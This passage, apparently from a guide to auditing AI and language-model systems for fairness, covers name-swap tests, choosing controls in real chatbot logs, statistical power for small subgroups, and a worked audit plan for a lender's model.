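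Results from one country, job or model are therefore weak evidence about another. They also go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that OpenAI's models had a gap in favor of White names in 2023, a 0.6-point gap in favor of Black names by 2024, and no significant gap in 2026. An employer should test the version it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions.

### Conversations with real users

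Hiring tests examine fairness to the people a model assesses. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) instead studies fairness to the person asking, using real chats and users' first names, which some chatbots store. It looks mainly for answers that are worse for some users or that repeat harmful stereotypes. A single user would rarely notice these differences in the answers, but they could matter across hundreds of millions of people.

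An auditor who uses real conversations must again choose controls, because different groups ask for different things. For example, a chatbot might answer programming questions well more often than health questions, regardless of who asks.

| Type of request | Answered well | Share of group A's requests | Share of group B's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Health | 80% | 20% | 60% |
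| All requests, group A | 92% | | |
| All requests, group B | 86% | | |

Controlling for the type of request removes the 6-point gap. The control is reasonable if health questions are simply harder. But if the developer put less work into them, the control hides a disparity that the developer could have avoided, just as controlling for postcode hid one in the lender's case.

An auditor can avoid choosing which variables to control for by sending the same request under different names, but this tests only the effect of the name, and the wording of a request can matter more. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a widely used language-identification program that classified 13.2% of tweets in African-American English as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in dialects more typical of White Americans. Swapping the names on the tweets would not have revealed this difference. The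 chapter argues that it would be wrong to control for features such as formality here, because the question is whether the tool works less well for one group of users.

Auditors usually have to guess users' groups too. In the language study, researchers used a model to sort tweets by dialect, but many Black Americans do not write in African American English, so the result describes kinds of text better than groups of people. Logs also leave people out. If users who get poor answers give up on a chatbot, the remaining conversations will make it look better than it was.

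### Small groups and many comparisons

An audit that looks separately at, say, older Hispanic women soon runs short of people. Ferrara argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The thesis proposes ordinary significance tests for large groups, Bayesian methods for small ones, and a statement of the smallest disparity the data could reveal. For a comparison of two approval rates near p, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, that is roughly

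smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

if the auditor wants an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes an approval rate of 50% and a comparison group of 1,000.

| People in the subgroup | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 200 | 11 points |
| 50 | 20 points |

An audit of a subgroup of 50 people would usually miss a true gap of 10 percentage points, and it could also find a gap that does not exist. Even if the model approved every group at the same 50% rate, a subgroup of 50 would fall below four fifths of the larger group's rate about 8% of the time. An auditor who checked ten such subgroups would flag at least one more than half the time.

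This problem affects name swaps less, because an auditor can put any name on any number of files. A comparison based on repayment or job performance is limited to real people whose outcomes are known.

### A worked audit plan

Suppose the lender that considered both payment history and postcode now uses a language model to make its decisions. The model reads each application, including the name, and applies the lender's old rules to the same 2,000 applicants. Under those rules alone, group B's approval rate is 26 percentage points lower overall, and 10 points lower at equal risk because of the postcode rule. The model also lowers the chance of approval by 2 points when the name is typical of group B. The auditor doesn't know the rules or any of these effects in advance.

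The auditor begins by asking whether the model treats the same application differently under a different name, and whether it refuses group B's applicants more often than others who are equally likely to repay. The estimand for the first question is the average change in approval over the lender's 2,000 real applications when only the name changes. The estimand for the second is the gap in approval rates at equal risk, averaged over all applicants.

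The name test needs long lists of names with similar class and age associations, but no controls. For the second question, the auditor controls only for estimated risk of default, so that each fact in the file counts only as far as it predicts default. The auditor leaves out notes that staff wrote after the decision, because the decision may have influenced what they wrote.

To check the measurements, the auditor next compares a sample of files with the original documents, separately for each group, and finds out whether the lender records late payments as defaults as quickly for one group as for the other. If applicants did not state their group, the auditor reports a range instead of relying on guesses about it. The lender also approves a small random sample of people the model would refuse, to learn how many of them repay.

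For the name test, the auditor submits every application under both kinds of name, using the lender's actual instructions. Suppose the decision changes for 100 of 2,000 applications, 70 in favor of the group A name and 30 in favor of the group B name. The net difference is 40 applications, or 2 percentage points. The auditor repeats the test with reworded instructions and a second list of names, and submits some applications twice unchanged to measure noise.

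In the sensitivity analysis for the second question, the auditor works out what could explain a gap of 12 points at equal risk. If the auditor's data lack a legitimate fact worth 20 points to an applicant, that fact could explain the whole gap only if it were 60 percentage points less common in group B, among people with the same estimated risk. The auditor also recalculates the gap with plausible errors in the risk estimates.

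| Comparison | Held constant | Gap against group B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw approval rates | Nothing | 28 points | 24 to 32 |
| Equal risk | Estimated risk of default | 12 points | 8 to 16 |
| Name swap | Everything but the name | 2 points | 1 to 3 |

The intervals cover only sampling error, so the published report gives the results of the other checks beside them. It includes the model version, the instructions, the lists of names, and every planned comparison with the smallest gap it could have detected. The auditor then swaps postcodes to find the source of the other 10 points. After that, the lender can remove postcode from the applications and run the audit again.
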